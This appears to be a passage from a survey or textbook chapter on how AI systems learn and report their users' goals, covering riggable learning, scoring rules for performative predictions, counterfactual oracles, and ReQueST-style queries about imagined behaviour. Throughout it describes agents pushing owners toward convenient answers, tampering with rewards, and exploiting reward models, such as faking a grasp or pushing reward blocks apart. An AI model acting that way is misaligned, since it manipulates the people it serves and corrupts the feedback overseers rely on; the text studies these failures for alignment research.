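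Armstrong sets two conditions for avoiding this. First, the agent must judge its future actions by the values it will hold then, because an agent that judges them by its present values resists learning even when it can't predict what it will learn. Second, no action may change the probability the agent expects to assign to any set of values. Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics", by analogy with the rule of probability that a person who knows what they will believe tomorrow should believe it today. Unriggability is a later version of the same idea.

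Armstrong found that the second condition needed strengthening, because an agent can keep its overall probabilities steady and still avoid information. Suppose one of the agent's two options is easy and the other hard, but it doesn't yet know which is which. A reliable source is about to tell it that the hard one is right. Cake and death remain equally likely to be right, but the agent now expects 1 instead of 1.5, so it would rather not hear the news. Armstrong therefore requires the expected probabilities to stay fixed given any fact. This stricter version would also rule out the chess program's trick, because given that the coin lands heads, reversing the reward changes the program's goal from a white victory to a black one.

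Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets the strict condition, and offers a cruder design that makes an agent indifferent to changes in its goal. When the agent switches from reward function u to reward function v, a correction cancels the difference:

reward after the switch = v − (v expected after the switch) + (u expected without the switch)

If the household robot is about to cook for 10 points and its owner tells it to wash for 4, it still expects 4 − 4 + 10 = 10 points, so it gains nothing by blocking or provoking the instruction. But it has no reason to find out what the owner wants. It also attaches no value to its future goal until the switch, so it would use the last of the washing powder to get a saucepan very slightly cleaner. Armstrong also mentions that such an agent might not maintain the machinery that updates its goal.

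### Learning what the owner would have said

Armstrong and colleagues offer a more general fix, which they illustrate with a reward function written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago cannot affect its goal, but if it is told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. They propose telling the agent to maximise the reward function that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but that message is not evidence of what the envelope would have contained without it.

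The same step can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Engineers pick a default policy, and the system's goal becomes whatever it would have concluded by following that policy. The household robot's default might be to ask a plain question as soon as its owner comes home. Pushing would then waste 2 points and spoil the robot's best evidence of how the owner would have answered the plain question. In the grid simulation, the default was to walk straight to the mother. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary program asked the father, who was nearer, and averaged 2.45 points by the mother's standard. The repaired program asked the mother and averaged 5.0.

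The repair depends on someone choosing a good default, and in the simulation the mother is right by assumption. A robot that always concludes "wash" is also uninfluenceable, but it is useless. An uninfluenceable goal also does not protect the owner from every kind of manipulation. If the goal is to see the owner smile after dinner, the robot cannot change the goal, but it can still pester the owner into smiling. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) covers a wider set of such problems and describes design principles that remove an agent's motive to tamper with its reward function or with the information that goes into it.

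Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a serious practical drawback. A learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable process must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This is a problem for goal reports, which are meant to let people correct the system while it runs. A system that learns from those corrections and also earns reward under the corrected goal has the same motive as the household robot to influence the corrections.

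### A robot that only reports

Now suppose the robot only says whether it thinks the owner wants dinner or clean clothes, and the owner or another machine does the work. The robot earns nothing from cooking, so pushing the owner towards it would only lose it 2 points. The observer in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' model is an extreme case because it only produces estimates and can't push anyone who doesn't read them.

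However, engineers need some standard for training a reporter, and an obvious one is whether the report matches what the owner later says. Suppose they give the robot one point for each match. If it leaves an undecided owner alone, its report matches 50% of the time. If it pushes the owner towards an answer and then reports that answer, its report matches 100% of the time, so it again has a motive to push. A robot that earns points for cooking pushes only towards cooking, but a reporter gains just as much from pushing towards washing, and does best with whichever answer the owner is easier to talk into. If the owner has already decided and the robot can ask before it reports, asking earns as many points as pushing. The risk is greatest with undecided owners, who are probably also the easiest to influence.

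Some training methods do not create this motive. If engineers train a reporter on a fixed record of past answers, the training never rewards it for influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways the problem could still arise. A system might compare possible reports by the score it expects from each. Competition might favour systems whose reports happen to influence people. A system that learned from historical data might start to exploit its influence once it is in use.

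When a system succeeds in influencing what a person wants, the influence can be hard to detect afterwards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models AI systems whose actions can change people's preferences, and finds that existing alignment techniques may reward questionable influence in such settings. If the robot's remark about the fish makes the owner actually want dinner, the report "you want dinner" is both faithful and correct, so comparing it with the owner's wishes would reveal nothing wrong.

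### Scoring reports without rewarding influence

People who grade forecasts usually rely on *proper scoring rules*, under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting the probabilities they believe. One example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared gap between the reported probability and what happens, counted as 1 or 0. If the robot reports a probability p that the owner will say "cook", and the true probability is f, then

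expected penalty = (p − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term measures the robot's error, and the second measures how unpredictable the owner is. Normally a forecaster can reduce only the first, so it does best by reporting honestly. A robot that can push its owner toward a choice can also reduce the second. If the owner is undecided, an honest report of 50% has an expected penalty of 0.25. If the robot first pushes the owner into a definite choice, an honest report of 100% has a penalty of 0. The score therefore rewards the push, even though the robot's report is accurate in both cases.

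If the report influences the owner, the score can also reward inaccuracy. Suppose the probability that the owner says "cook" is 40% plus a third of whatever probability the robot reports. A report of 60% is then accurate, since 40% + 20% = 60%, and its expected penalty is 0.240. A report of 70% raises the true probability to only about 63%, but the expected penalty falls to 0.237 because the owner has become more predictable. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring report is almost never the accurate one, except possibly at the extremes. In their simulations of a simple case, errors above 5–10% were common. When there are two possible answers and the report's influence is limited, they can design rules that bring the best report as close to accurate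 as they like. They prove that this is impossible with three or more answers, as there would be if "go shopping" were added to the robot's list.

Asking for a separate prediction about each option creates another difficulty, because the robot can sometimes lower its expected penalty by lying. Suppose it reports how likely the owner is to be pleased with each task, and the owner picks the task with the higher figure. The true figures are 50% for cooking and 25% for washing. If the robot reports them honestly, the owner chooses cooking and the expected penalty is 0.25. If it reports 20% for cooking, the owner chooses washing and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. The owner never discovers the lie because cooking isn't tried. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, adapt these figures from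 earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. They prove that no ordinary scoring rule guarantees accurate reports if the reports can affect the user's choice in any way.

One proposed alternative is to reward the reporter according to how well things turn out for the user. Boeken and colleagues show that this aligns the reporter's interests with the user's, and that under some conditions adding a small accuracy score also makes the forecast for the chosen option accurate. But this suits goal reports badly, because someone would have to know how much the owner values each outcome, which is the information the report is supposed to provide. It would also give the robot back its original stake in the result, with 10 points for a dinner and 4 for clean clothes. Another proposal is to choose at random occasionally, so that every option has some chance of being tested. Hudson objects that people often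 can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option.

Hudson's own solution is to use two or more reporters and give each its accuracy score minus the average score of the others. Making the owner more predictable raises every reporter's accuracy score equally, so none gains by it. Suppose one reporter claims 20% for cooking, another reports the true 50%, and the owner uses the more favourable figure for each task. The owner then cooks, and the first reporter scores 0.09 less than the second. In a simple simulation, Hudson found that training on this score could remove manipulative behaviour a model had already learned. The main proof assumes that all the reporters know the same things. If one of them secretly influenced the owner, it could report 100% while its rival still reported 50%, and it would score 0.25 more, so this competition could make secret influence more attractive.

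A different approach keeps a single reporter and removes the reward for predictability from its score. Boeken and colleagues estimate how unpredictable the outcome was and subtract that from the penalty, leaving only the error, (p − f)². An honest 50% and an honest 100% after a push then both have an expected penalty of 0, so any disadvantage to pushing is enough to discourage it. In the example where the report influences the owner, 60% now scores better than 70%. However, engineers can't estimate unpredictability from one answer. They need at least two outcomes for each option under the same forecast, so they would have to pool many evenings or many similar owners. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) instead assumes that the user can sometimes audit the forecaster, and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in that setting.

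*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes scoring a report only when nobody reads it. The engineers hide some reports at random, without the reporter knowing in advance, then wait to see what happens and score those reports automatically. A report that people read scores zero whatever it contains. The reporter therefore does best by predicting what would happen if its report stayed hidden, and it can't raise its score by wording the report to sway readers.

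This is a defect in many applications, because readers want to know what will happen after they have read the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies whose investors reacted to published forecasts. Its error fell to zero for the hidden predictions but not for the published ones. For goal reports, the same property is mostly an advantage, because the report should contain something close to what the owner would have said without reading it. The exception is when the owner learns something from the report and changes their mind for good reason.

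The method is slow because the reporter learns only from the hidden cases. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which reports go unread only in the system's planning model, so people can read every real report. However, the system's predictions are then only as good as that model. Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider restricting the reporter to a short list of safe answers. This leaves little room for persuasion, but the single word "cook" may still settle the matter for an undecided owner.

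Even an accurate report can change what its reader does next. Hiding the report prevents this, but the reporter can still influence the owner in other ways. If it remarked on the fish earlier in the day, for example, that would affect the owner's answer whether or not anyone read the report. A reporter with this kind of score would therefore need to have no other contact with the owner, or someone else would have to decide what it may ask. Engineers can also avoid some of the problem by having the reporter learn from simulated behaviour.

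## Learning goals from questions about hypothetical behaviour

A *hypothetical query* is a question about behaviour that a system has imagined or simulated but not carried out. For example, the coffee robot can imagine two routes for a trip it has never made, show both to its user and learn from the user's choice. Hypothetical queries can cover situations that never came up in the demonstrations, including dangerous ones.

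### Two answers from the coffee robot's user

Suppose the laptop stood at the far end of the table during the demonstrations, so the quickest route also stayed well away from it. The user took that route every time. Two goals fit the demonstrations equally well, one that values speed and one that values distance from the laptop, and the robot gives each a probability of 50%. Further demonstrations with the laptop in the same place would not change these probabilities.

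The robot now imagines the laptop right beside the quick route and asks the user to choose between that route and a detour. If the user values speed, the quick route is worth one point more. If the user values distance, the detour is worth one point more. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 2:

P(user picks the detour | distance goal) = e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88

P(user picks the detour | speed goal) = 1 / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.12

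The user picks the detour. Since the two goals started out level, the distance goal rises to 88%. If the user then chooses the detour in a second imagined scene with the same reward gap, it rises again:

0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.98

The robot has learned from two answers what it could not learn from a year of demonstrations, but the answers can also mislead it. A user who values distance picks the detour both times in about 78% of cases, gives one answer each way in 21%, and picks the quick route twice in a little over 1%, which leaves the robot 98% sure of the wrong goal. The calculation also treats the two answers as independent. If the user misread the first picture and the robot shows it again, the second answer adds very little, so the robot should show a different scene.

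The choice of question matters as much as the number of questions. If the robot asks whether the user prefers a level cup or a tilted one, the user would give the same answer under either goal, so the probabilities stay at 50%. If it finds a pair of routes whose rewards differ by two points instead of one, a single answer raises the probability of the favoured goal to 98%. Larger differences in reward therefore make each answer more informative, as long as the user can still understand the options.

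It also helps if the two clips differ in only one respect. If the detour is also the smoother ride, the user's choice doesn't show which feature they preferred. *PRIMT* (2025) uses large general-purpose AI models (foundation models) to edit a few steps of a recorded behaviour and leave the rest identical, so the reward model can attribute the preference to the edited steps. However, PRIMT also relies on foundation models for the feedback, and a robot can only learn its own user's goal by asking that user.

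The robot divides its probability between only two candidates, so the 98% measures how likely one is relative to the other. If the user chose the detour because a cat was asleep beside the quick route, neither candidate is right, but the robot would still assign 98% to one of them.

### From recorded data to imagined clips

Someone gave the coffee robot two candidate goals and a question to distinguish them. A neural reward model has no short list of candidate goals, so a program has to search for useful questions. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for this called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It is meant for cases where the user can recognise good and unsafe behaviour, but nobody has written down a reward function or a list of unsafe situations.

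ReQueST starts with recordings of actions in the environment and their results, without any rewards. It uses them to train a *world model*, a simulator that predicts what will follow a given action. When the recordings are images, a second network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, which makes the later search much easier, and turns the numbers back into a picture for the user.

The program then uses the world model to compose clips of behaviour. The user labels every step of a clip as good, unsafe or neutral, and the program retrains its reward model on all the labels so far. It composes new clips with the updated reward model and repeats the cycle until the user is satisfied. An agent acts only after that. It simulates many possible courses of action in the world model and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward.

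The reward model predicts a label and converts it into a number:

reward = P(good) × R_good + P(unsafe) × R_unsafe + P(neutral) × R_neutral

The user supplies the labels, but the engineers choose the three values of R. Reddy and colleagues set good to 1 and unsafe to −10 in one test, and good to 10 and unsafe to −1 in another, with neutral at 0 in both. If the model gives a step a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe, the step is worth −0.1 with the first set of values and 8.9 with the second. An agent would avoid it in the first case and seek it out in the second, although the user's labels are the same. How much danger to accept for a good result is a large part of anyone's goal, but this version of ReQueST does not learn this from the user.

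### Four ways to choose a question

Ideally, the program would choose the clip whose label would most improve the final agent. Nobody can compute that for realistic tasks, because it requires averaging over everything a retrained agent might do. ReQueST instead searches for four kinds of clip, each of which approximates part of that ideal choice.

| Kind of clip | What the program searches for | Example for the coffee robot |
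|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain | Steps on which several reward models disagree | A quick route close to the laptop |
| Highest predicted reward | The best behaviour according to the current reward model | The robot's idea of a perfect trip |
| Lowest predicted reward | The worst behaviour according to the current reward model | Coffee poured over the keyboard |
| Most novel | Behaviour unlike any clip the user has labelled | The cup standing still in a corner |

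To measure uncertainty, the program trains several reward models on the same labels from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to match on behaviour the user has labelled and differ elsewhere. For the coffee robot, one model might have based its rewards on speed and another on distance, and the search would find the scene where their predictions conflict. Comparing the models can't reveal a mistake they all share, which is one reason to use other kinds of clip as well.

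An unrestricted search can produce nonsense, such as a cup in two places at once. ReQueST therefore gives each clip a total score of

J(clip) + λ × log p(clip)

where J measures how well the clip fits one of the four descriptions and p is its probability according to the world model. With λ = 0 the search ignores realism, and as λ grows it keeps closer to what could happen. The best setting varied between tests. In a simple navigation task the program needed λ = 0, because the useful questions were about places that the agent could not reach in one step. In a driving game, full realism worked best. There, Reddy and colleagues also had to begin each clip from a real recorded frame, because clips with an invented start were incomprehensible.

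These scores also avoid the household robot's problem, which was that it gained by pushing its owner towards "cook". ReQueST calculates a clip's score from the clip and the current models, before the user answers. The answer can't raise the score, so the search does not select clips for their ability to provoke a convenient one. A clip may still sway the user by accident.

### The highest-rated clip as a goal report

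When the system asks the user to label a clip with the highest predicted reward, it also reports its goal, because the clip shows what it would do if it acted on the goal it has inferred so far. Suppose the coffee robot has learned from a few labels that more distance from the laptop is better, with nothing to suggest a limit. Its highest-rated clip might show the arm stretching away from the table and holding the coffee over the carpet. The user labels this as bad, and the robot learns that distance matters only up to a point.

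Reddy and colleagues observed something similar in their navigation task, in which an agent had to reach a target area on a square map and avoid a trap. The first demonstrations showed neutral positions in the lower left and good ones further up and to the right, inside the target. The reward model extrapolated the trend and gave its highest ratings to positions in the upper right corner, well past the target. A simulated user labelled these positions neutral. After a few more rounds, the highest-rated positions clustered inside the target and the lowest-rated ones inside the trap.

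The user can also use the clips to decide when to stop. If the highest-rated and lowest-rated clips both look right, the reward model has probably learned the task. Reddy and colleagues add that the clips with the most uncertain ratings should by then be hard for the user to judge too. If the reward models disagree about a clip that the user finds easy to judge, they need more training.

A clip doesn't show why it was rated highly. For example, a trip that stays away from the laptop might score well because it avoids the laptop or because that side of the table is better lit. Reports can also take forms other than sample behaviour, and researchers have compared sample behaviour with explanations in a robot study.

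### The tests with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST in three settings: recognising handwritten digits, the navigation task, and a driving game viewed from above. Programs simulated the users and labelled clips using the true reward function. In the first two settings, the final test differed sharply from training. The digit task used the digits 5–9 for training and 0–4 for the test. The navigating agent started in the lower left corner during training but in the upper right for the test, with the trap between it and the target.

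ReQueST was mainly compared with two systems that could ask only about behaviour from the training environment. One acted on its current reward model and the other acted at random. ReQueST's final performance was at least twice as good as theirs. In the navigation task, its reward model classified 100% of unsafe states as unsafe, and its agent never entered the trap. The other two systems learned to recognise no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

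These figures show that questions about imagined behaviour can reveal dangers that training would miss, but the navigation task was designed to produce this result. An agent that starts in the lower left rarely reaches a trap in the upper right. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the rule for the agent's movement by hand, and each question concerned a single jump from the starting point to anywhere on the map, so in effect it was about whether that place was safe. When the researchers tested the digit and navigation systems in the same conditions as training, ReQueST did no better than the comparison systems and sometimes did worse.

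ReQueST benefited both from having a world model and from choosing its questions well. To separate the two effects, Reddy and colleagues compared it with a system that drew clips at random from the same models. ReQueST learned faster on the digits and in navigation, and performed much better in the driving game.

They also removed each kind of clip in turn. In navigation, only removing the most uncertain clips made results worse, while in the driving game, removing the lowest-rated clips hurt most, because unsafe driving is rare in the data unless the program searches for it. Removing the highest-rated clips did no measurable harm in navigation, where the other three kinds could make up for them. However, the experiment could not measure how useful those clips are as reports, because a simulated user labels whatever it receives and never has to decide whether the system has learned the right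 goal.

### Why the reward model needs fresh behaviour

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an agent acts in a game or a simulated robot's body, and a person occasionally compares two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The comparisons keep updating the reward model while the agent learns from it. In the paper's experiments, collecting all the comparisons before training the agent worked badly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the system learned to make a simulated robot do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent gathered about 70 hours of experience.

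When the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent exploited what was missing. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Leike, Martic and Legg explain in *Learning through human feedback* (2017) that the agent keeps exploring after the feedback stops and reaches situations that nobody has judged. The reward model's estimates of their value can be wrong, and the agent favours the situations whose estimates are too high.

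The 2017 paper concludes that human feedback generally "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". The reward model improves because people see what an optimiser does with it. A system that is supposed to report a goal before acting on it can still get this feedback, because the optimiser can work inside a world model. ReQueST does this by showing people the clips that its reward model rates highest. A Pong player trained this way could generate a clip of an endless rally, and a person could give it a low rating before any game began. The method is only as good as the world model, since an exploit that the world model can't simulate won't appear in a clip.

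People can also misjudge what they see. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. Showing people an imagined clip instead of a recorded one would not have helped, because the camera angle would be the same.

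Imagined clips can introduce another kind of error, because the world model can be wrong about what is possible. *RENEW* (2026) gives the example of two imagined journeys to the same goal, one that takes seven steps and one that takes three but passes through a wall. A person asked to choose the better performance may pick the shorter journey, and the reward model then learns to favour behaviour that exploits the world model's errors. The same person may pick the longer journey if asked which looks more physically realistic. *RENEW* uses answers about realism to repair the world model. A coffee robot could ask first whether a trip could happen and then whether the user would want it.

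### Real people and three apples

The simulated users in the 2019 work did not get bored or misread blurry images. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with paid contractors and used a three-dimensional arena shown from the agent's point of view. The agent had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge of the arena.

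Twenty contractors first spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena by keyboard. They were told to visit as much of it as possible, including the edges, without falling off. Their recordings were used to train the world model. Contractors spent another 10 hours judging imagined clips, drawing a curve with the mouse for each one to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions. The next 200 were those the reward model rated as high or as low as possible, so this version used only two of ReQueST's four kinds of question.

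The finished agent ate two apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half its attempts. A standard reinforcement learning agent, trained on the true rewards, ate all three but fell more than 900 times while it learned. Rahtz and colleagues counted every fall and found 3 to 20 times fewer with their method than with standard reinforcement learning. All of their method's falls during training were mistakes contractors made while exploring.

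In a second arena, the computer passed rewards to the agent through the distance between two blocks, so an agent could give itself a high reward by pushing the blocks apart. The standard agent did this and hardly learned the task. ReQueST's agent was the only one that could do the task, because people had marked contact with the blocks as bad in clips before the agent had a chance to benefit from pushing them apart.

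The weakest part of the system was a hand-written bonus that nobody had judged. The contractors' curves rose as the agent approached an apple, so the agent would score best by standing next to one forever. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a bonus for when the predicted reward rose high and then suddenly dropped, as it would when an apple disappeared. The agent found that it could collect the bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away and turning back. The search for highest-rated clips had used the learned reward without the bonus, so it did not target this behaviour. A goal report has to cover everything the agent will optimise, including anything engineers add later.

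The picture quality limited what people could judge. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to treat an apple as absent if they weren't sure, and to draw a zero if they couldn't tell what was happening. They write that their world models were not coherent or accurate enough for people to watch the finished agent there and approve it before it acted anywhere else, though this is possible in principle. They also chose some of the reward model's settings by how well the resulting agent performed in the actual arena, which they acknowledge nobody could do in a real-world task. World models have improved since 2022, but these problems show how much a report made of clips depends on the simulator that generates them.

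### Letting the user drive

ReQueST is also slow. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, ran it on the driving game with a real user and found that composing one 50-step clip took more than three minutes. The version that performed best on safety needed 75 clips, which meant about four hours of waiting.

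In DROPJ, the system built by Kazantzidis and colleagues, the user produces the clips by driving inside the world model for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. The program cuts the drives into short clips and shows them in random pairs. The user says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better. When they kept ReQueST's labels and changed only the source of the clips, the clips from the user's drives were more varied and led to a higher average score, though with ten trials per system the evidence for the higher score was weak (p = 0.06).

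DROPJ also records why the user rejected a clip. An ordinary comparison trains the reward model to predict the user's choice with a probability of 1. DROPJ keeps that target for pairs in which one clip is unsafe and lowers it to 0.75 when both are safe. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, a target of 0.75 corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.1 points between the clips, while a target of 1 makes the gap as large as training allows. The learned reward therefore gives safety more weight than speed. After 500 comparisons, the car left the road significantly less often than with ordinary comparisons, and it drove more slowly round bends.

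Two labellers gave fairly consistent answers when they judged the same 600 pairs. Both skipped 172 of them, partly because some of the simulator's output was unintelligible. Where both gave an answer, they disagreed on about 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of the rest. When Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately corrupted the answers to pairs with an unsafe clip, the system still worked to some extent with up to 10% of them wrong, but failed beyond 15%.

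Importance weights can have unexpected effects. In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, slightly lowering the weight on collisions led to more collisions, as expected, but the car also hit more potholes because other cars knocked it into them. A user who read only the weights in a goal report would not have foreseen the increase in pothole hits.

DROPJ saves time but gives the user no report of the goals it has inferred. The user makes the clips before the reward model exists, so none of them shows what the model rates most highly. The user teaches the system for an hour and doesn't see what it has learned until the car drives off. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that engineers could start with the user's drives and then add a few rounds of ReQueST's search to cover anything the drives missed. Those rounds would also show the user the highest-rated clips and give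 them a chance to object.

### Where the world model comes from

None of these systems learned entirely from hypothetical behaviour. In the digit task, ReQueST learned its world model from a standard collection of images, and in the navigation task the researchers wrote the rule of movement themselves. In the driving game, it learned the model from random actions in the environment, and random driving goes off the road. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the system may visit unsafe states at this stage. They add that engineers can reuse one world model for any number of later tasks, so they only have to collect the data once, and that safe demonstrations or records of past failures could replace the random actions.

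Rahtz and colleagues followed the suggestion to use safe demonstrations, but their contractors still occasionally fell off the edge. When the researchers removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole process, the agent was about as safe as before. It only needed to recognise that it was close to an edge, and the safe recordings showed plenty of edges.

Other tasks give less warning. Rahtz and colleagues mention a robot that holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous. They suggest training the world model on plastic cups and hoping that it generalises. The coffee robot's engineers could spill water on an old keyboard a few times, so that the robot can imagine a spill well enough to ask about one. Someone or something still has to act to produce the training recordings, and whether that is unavoidable in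 principle is a separate question. But the actions can be ones that do little damage, and they can happen before the system has inferred any goal to pursue.

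## Choosing the form of the report

A clip of the coffee robot's highest-rated trip is one way to report its goal. The robot could also print its weights, write a sentence or offer a choice between rival goals. Suppose it has concluded that its user wants coffee quickly and doesn't mind the cup passing near the laptop:

| Form | The coffee robot's report | What the user can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
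| Weights | Level cup 3, speed 1, laptop 0 | What the robot will do on a given trip |
| Sample behaviour | A clip of the cup passing close to the laptop | Why the robot chose that route |
| Sentence | "You want coffee quickly and don't mind the cup being near the laptop" | How much speed counts when it conflicts with something else |
| Choice between rivals | Two pictures, one for each goal that fits the demonstrations | Whether some third goal is the right one |

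### What a weight means

Weights have one clear advantage, which is that they state how the robot will trade one thing against another. Suppose the robot has learned that the laptop matters a little, and scores each trip by

reward = 0.02 × (closest distance to the laptop in cm) − 0.1 × (duration in seconds)

Ten extra centimetres and two seconds are each worth 0.2 points, so the robot will take a detour that keeps the cup ten centimetres further away if the detour adds less than two seconds to the trip. Most users could say whether they agree with that trade-off.

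The weights themselves are harder to judge. If the engineers measure distance in metres, the laptop's weight becomes 2 instead of 0.02, but the robot behaves the same. A user who compares 2 with 0.1 may conclude that the robot gives the laptop far more importance than speed. A correct set of weights can also look wrong because, as the corridor example showed, very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Reporting "up to two seconds for ten centimetres" avoids the problem with units, and engineers can calculate this trade-off from any set of weights over features that people understand.

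A weight near zero is also ambiguous, because it can reflect either indifference or neglect during the demonstrations. Merker and colleagues separate the two by giving each feature its own β in the noisy-choice model:

probability of a route ∝ exp(sum over features of β_i × w_i × feature_i)

Here w_i is how much the user cares about feature i, and β_i is how consistently the demonstrations reflect it. If β_laptop is zero, w_laptop drops out of the formula, so every possible value fits the demonstrations equally well. A learner that uses a single β for all features infers a low weight from inconsistent behaviour. It would report that the laptop doesn't matter to the user, even though the robot has learned almost nothing about w_laptop.

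### A sentence or a demonstration

Merker and colleagues designed a method that detects neglected features and reports them to the user. It does this by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Suppose that over five runs the cup passes 10, 35, 20, 50 and 15 cm from the laptop and is tilted by 2, 3, 2, 1 and 2 degrees. The standard deviation is about 16 cm for the distance and 0.7 degrees for the tilt, which suggests that the user was controlling the tilt and ignoring the distance.

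The program can't directly compare variation in centimetres with variation in degrees, and some features vary a lot however careful the user is. It therefore simulates users who care about different combinations of features and records how much each feature varies when a user attends to it and when they don't. It then finds the set of neglected features that best explains the variation in the real demonstrations.

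Features that nobody cares about, such as the distance to a fork, also vary widely. To avoid wasting the user's time on them, a language model first removes the features it judges a typical person would consider unnecessary for the task. This shortens the report, but if the language model removes a feature that matters, the robot will never ask about it.

The method has another weakness. In the earlier example where the laptop stood at the far end of the table, the quickest route always stayed well clear of it. The robot's distance from the laptop would hardly vary, so it would probably infer that its user was carefully avoiding the laptop.

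Once the program has found a neglected feature, the robot says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations that focus on that feature. When the robot learns from the new demonstrations, it gives that feature a high β and the others a low one. For the original demonstrations, it does the reverse.

Simulated users gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five more that focused on whatever the robot named. The robot generally recovered the true reward function with fewer extra demonstrations than when it named features at random. It had little to gain when users had neglected the cup's height above the table, because routes that did well on the other features often did well on height too.

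Simulated users can't misunderstand a sentence, so Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, which participants guided by hand. Each person taught the robot under three conditions, and the researchers balanced the order across participants:

- *No guidance*: the robot simply asked for demonstrations.
- *Watching*: the robot first carried the mug along the route it currently considered best.
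- *Explanation*: the robot named the feature it was uncertain about.

In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for a robot that had learned too little about staying away from people, and three for one that had learned too little about staying away from the laptop. The researchers told them beforehand that both mattered, along with keeping the mug upright and close to the table. They made sure the explanation always named the correct feature, so the study tested whether the explanation helped people teach, while the simulations tested the detection method.

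The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the robot's chosen routes, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst and best routes. The average change was +0.021 with an explanation, −0.016 after watching and −0.018 with no guidance. The explanation's advantage was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small, at about 4% of that gap.

Even this small advantage may not come from better demonstrations. The main analysis used a separate β for each feature only in the explanation condition, because that was the only condition in which the robot knew what its user had been told to focus on. Without that adjustment, the demonstrations given after an explanation also made the robot slightly worse, by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant, although explanations still did slightly better.

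The sentence therefore seems to have helped mainly because it let the robot know how to interpret the reply, which is useful in a goal report. A user who has watched the robot pass close to the laptop may respond by correcting the height of the mug, and the robot can't tell which flaw they had in mind. After watching, participants often misidentified the feature the robot had failed to learn, but after an explanation nearly all said they had emphasised the right one.

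Explanations did not make the work feel easier. Average scores on a standard workload questionnaire were 25.6 with an explanation and about 28 in the other two conditions, a difference that could easily be chance with 12 participants. Five participants preferred explanations, five preferred watching and two preferred no guidance. Those who preferred watching said it gave them a specific path to correct, while those who preferred explanations said these let them concentrate on one thing.

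Participants also misread the wording. Some took uncertainty about "distance to the laptop" as a request to keep as far away as possible. Others thought they should show the robot a safe working distance, and moved closer than they had without guidance. In the laptop task, participants' average distances were spread more than twice as widely as without guidance. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour and having the robot first ask whether the feature matters at all. A full goal report would also state what the robot currently assumes, since a user can't tell from "I am uncertain about the laptop" that the robot is about to ignore it.

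### Signals during the lesson

A robot can also report what it has learned while the person is still teaching. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang et al., 2019) studies a learner that predicts the teacher's next action. When the teacher picks up an object, the learner indicates the bin where it expects the object to go, and the teacher then puts the object in the correct bin. Each prediction gives the teacher a small sample of how the learner would behave, without the learner having to act on it.

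In an online study, 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. Each participant taught the task first without predictions and then with them. The effect depended on what was wrong with the learner:

| Learner | Effect of predictions on learning | Effect on the teacher |
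|---|---|---|
| Strongly expects the nearest bin | Better | Gave more outer-ring examples |
| No initial bias | No difference | Judged the learner's knowledge more accurately |
| Cannot represent shape | Worse | Gave more outer-ring examples, and overestimated the learner less |

No amount of teaching could fix the learner that couldn't represent shape, which was like a coffee robot with no feature for laptops. Participants who saw its predictions kept trying for longer and eventually realised that it would not learn the outer-ring rule. Without predictions, participants greatly overrated the learner.

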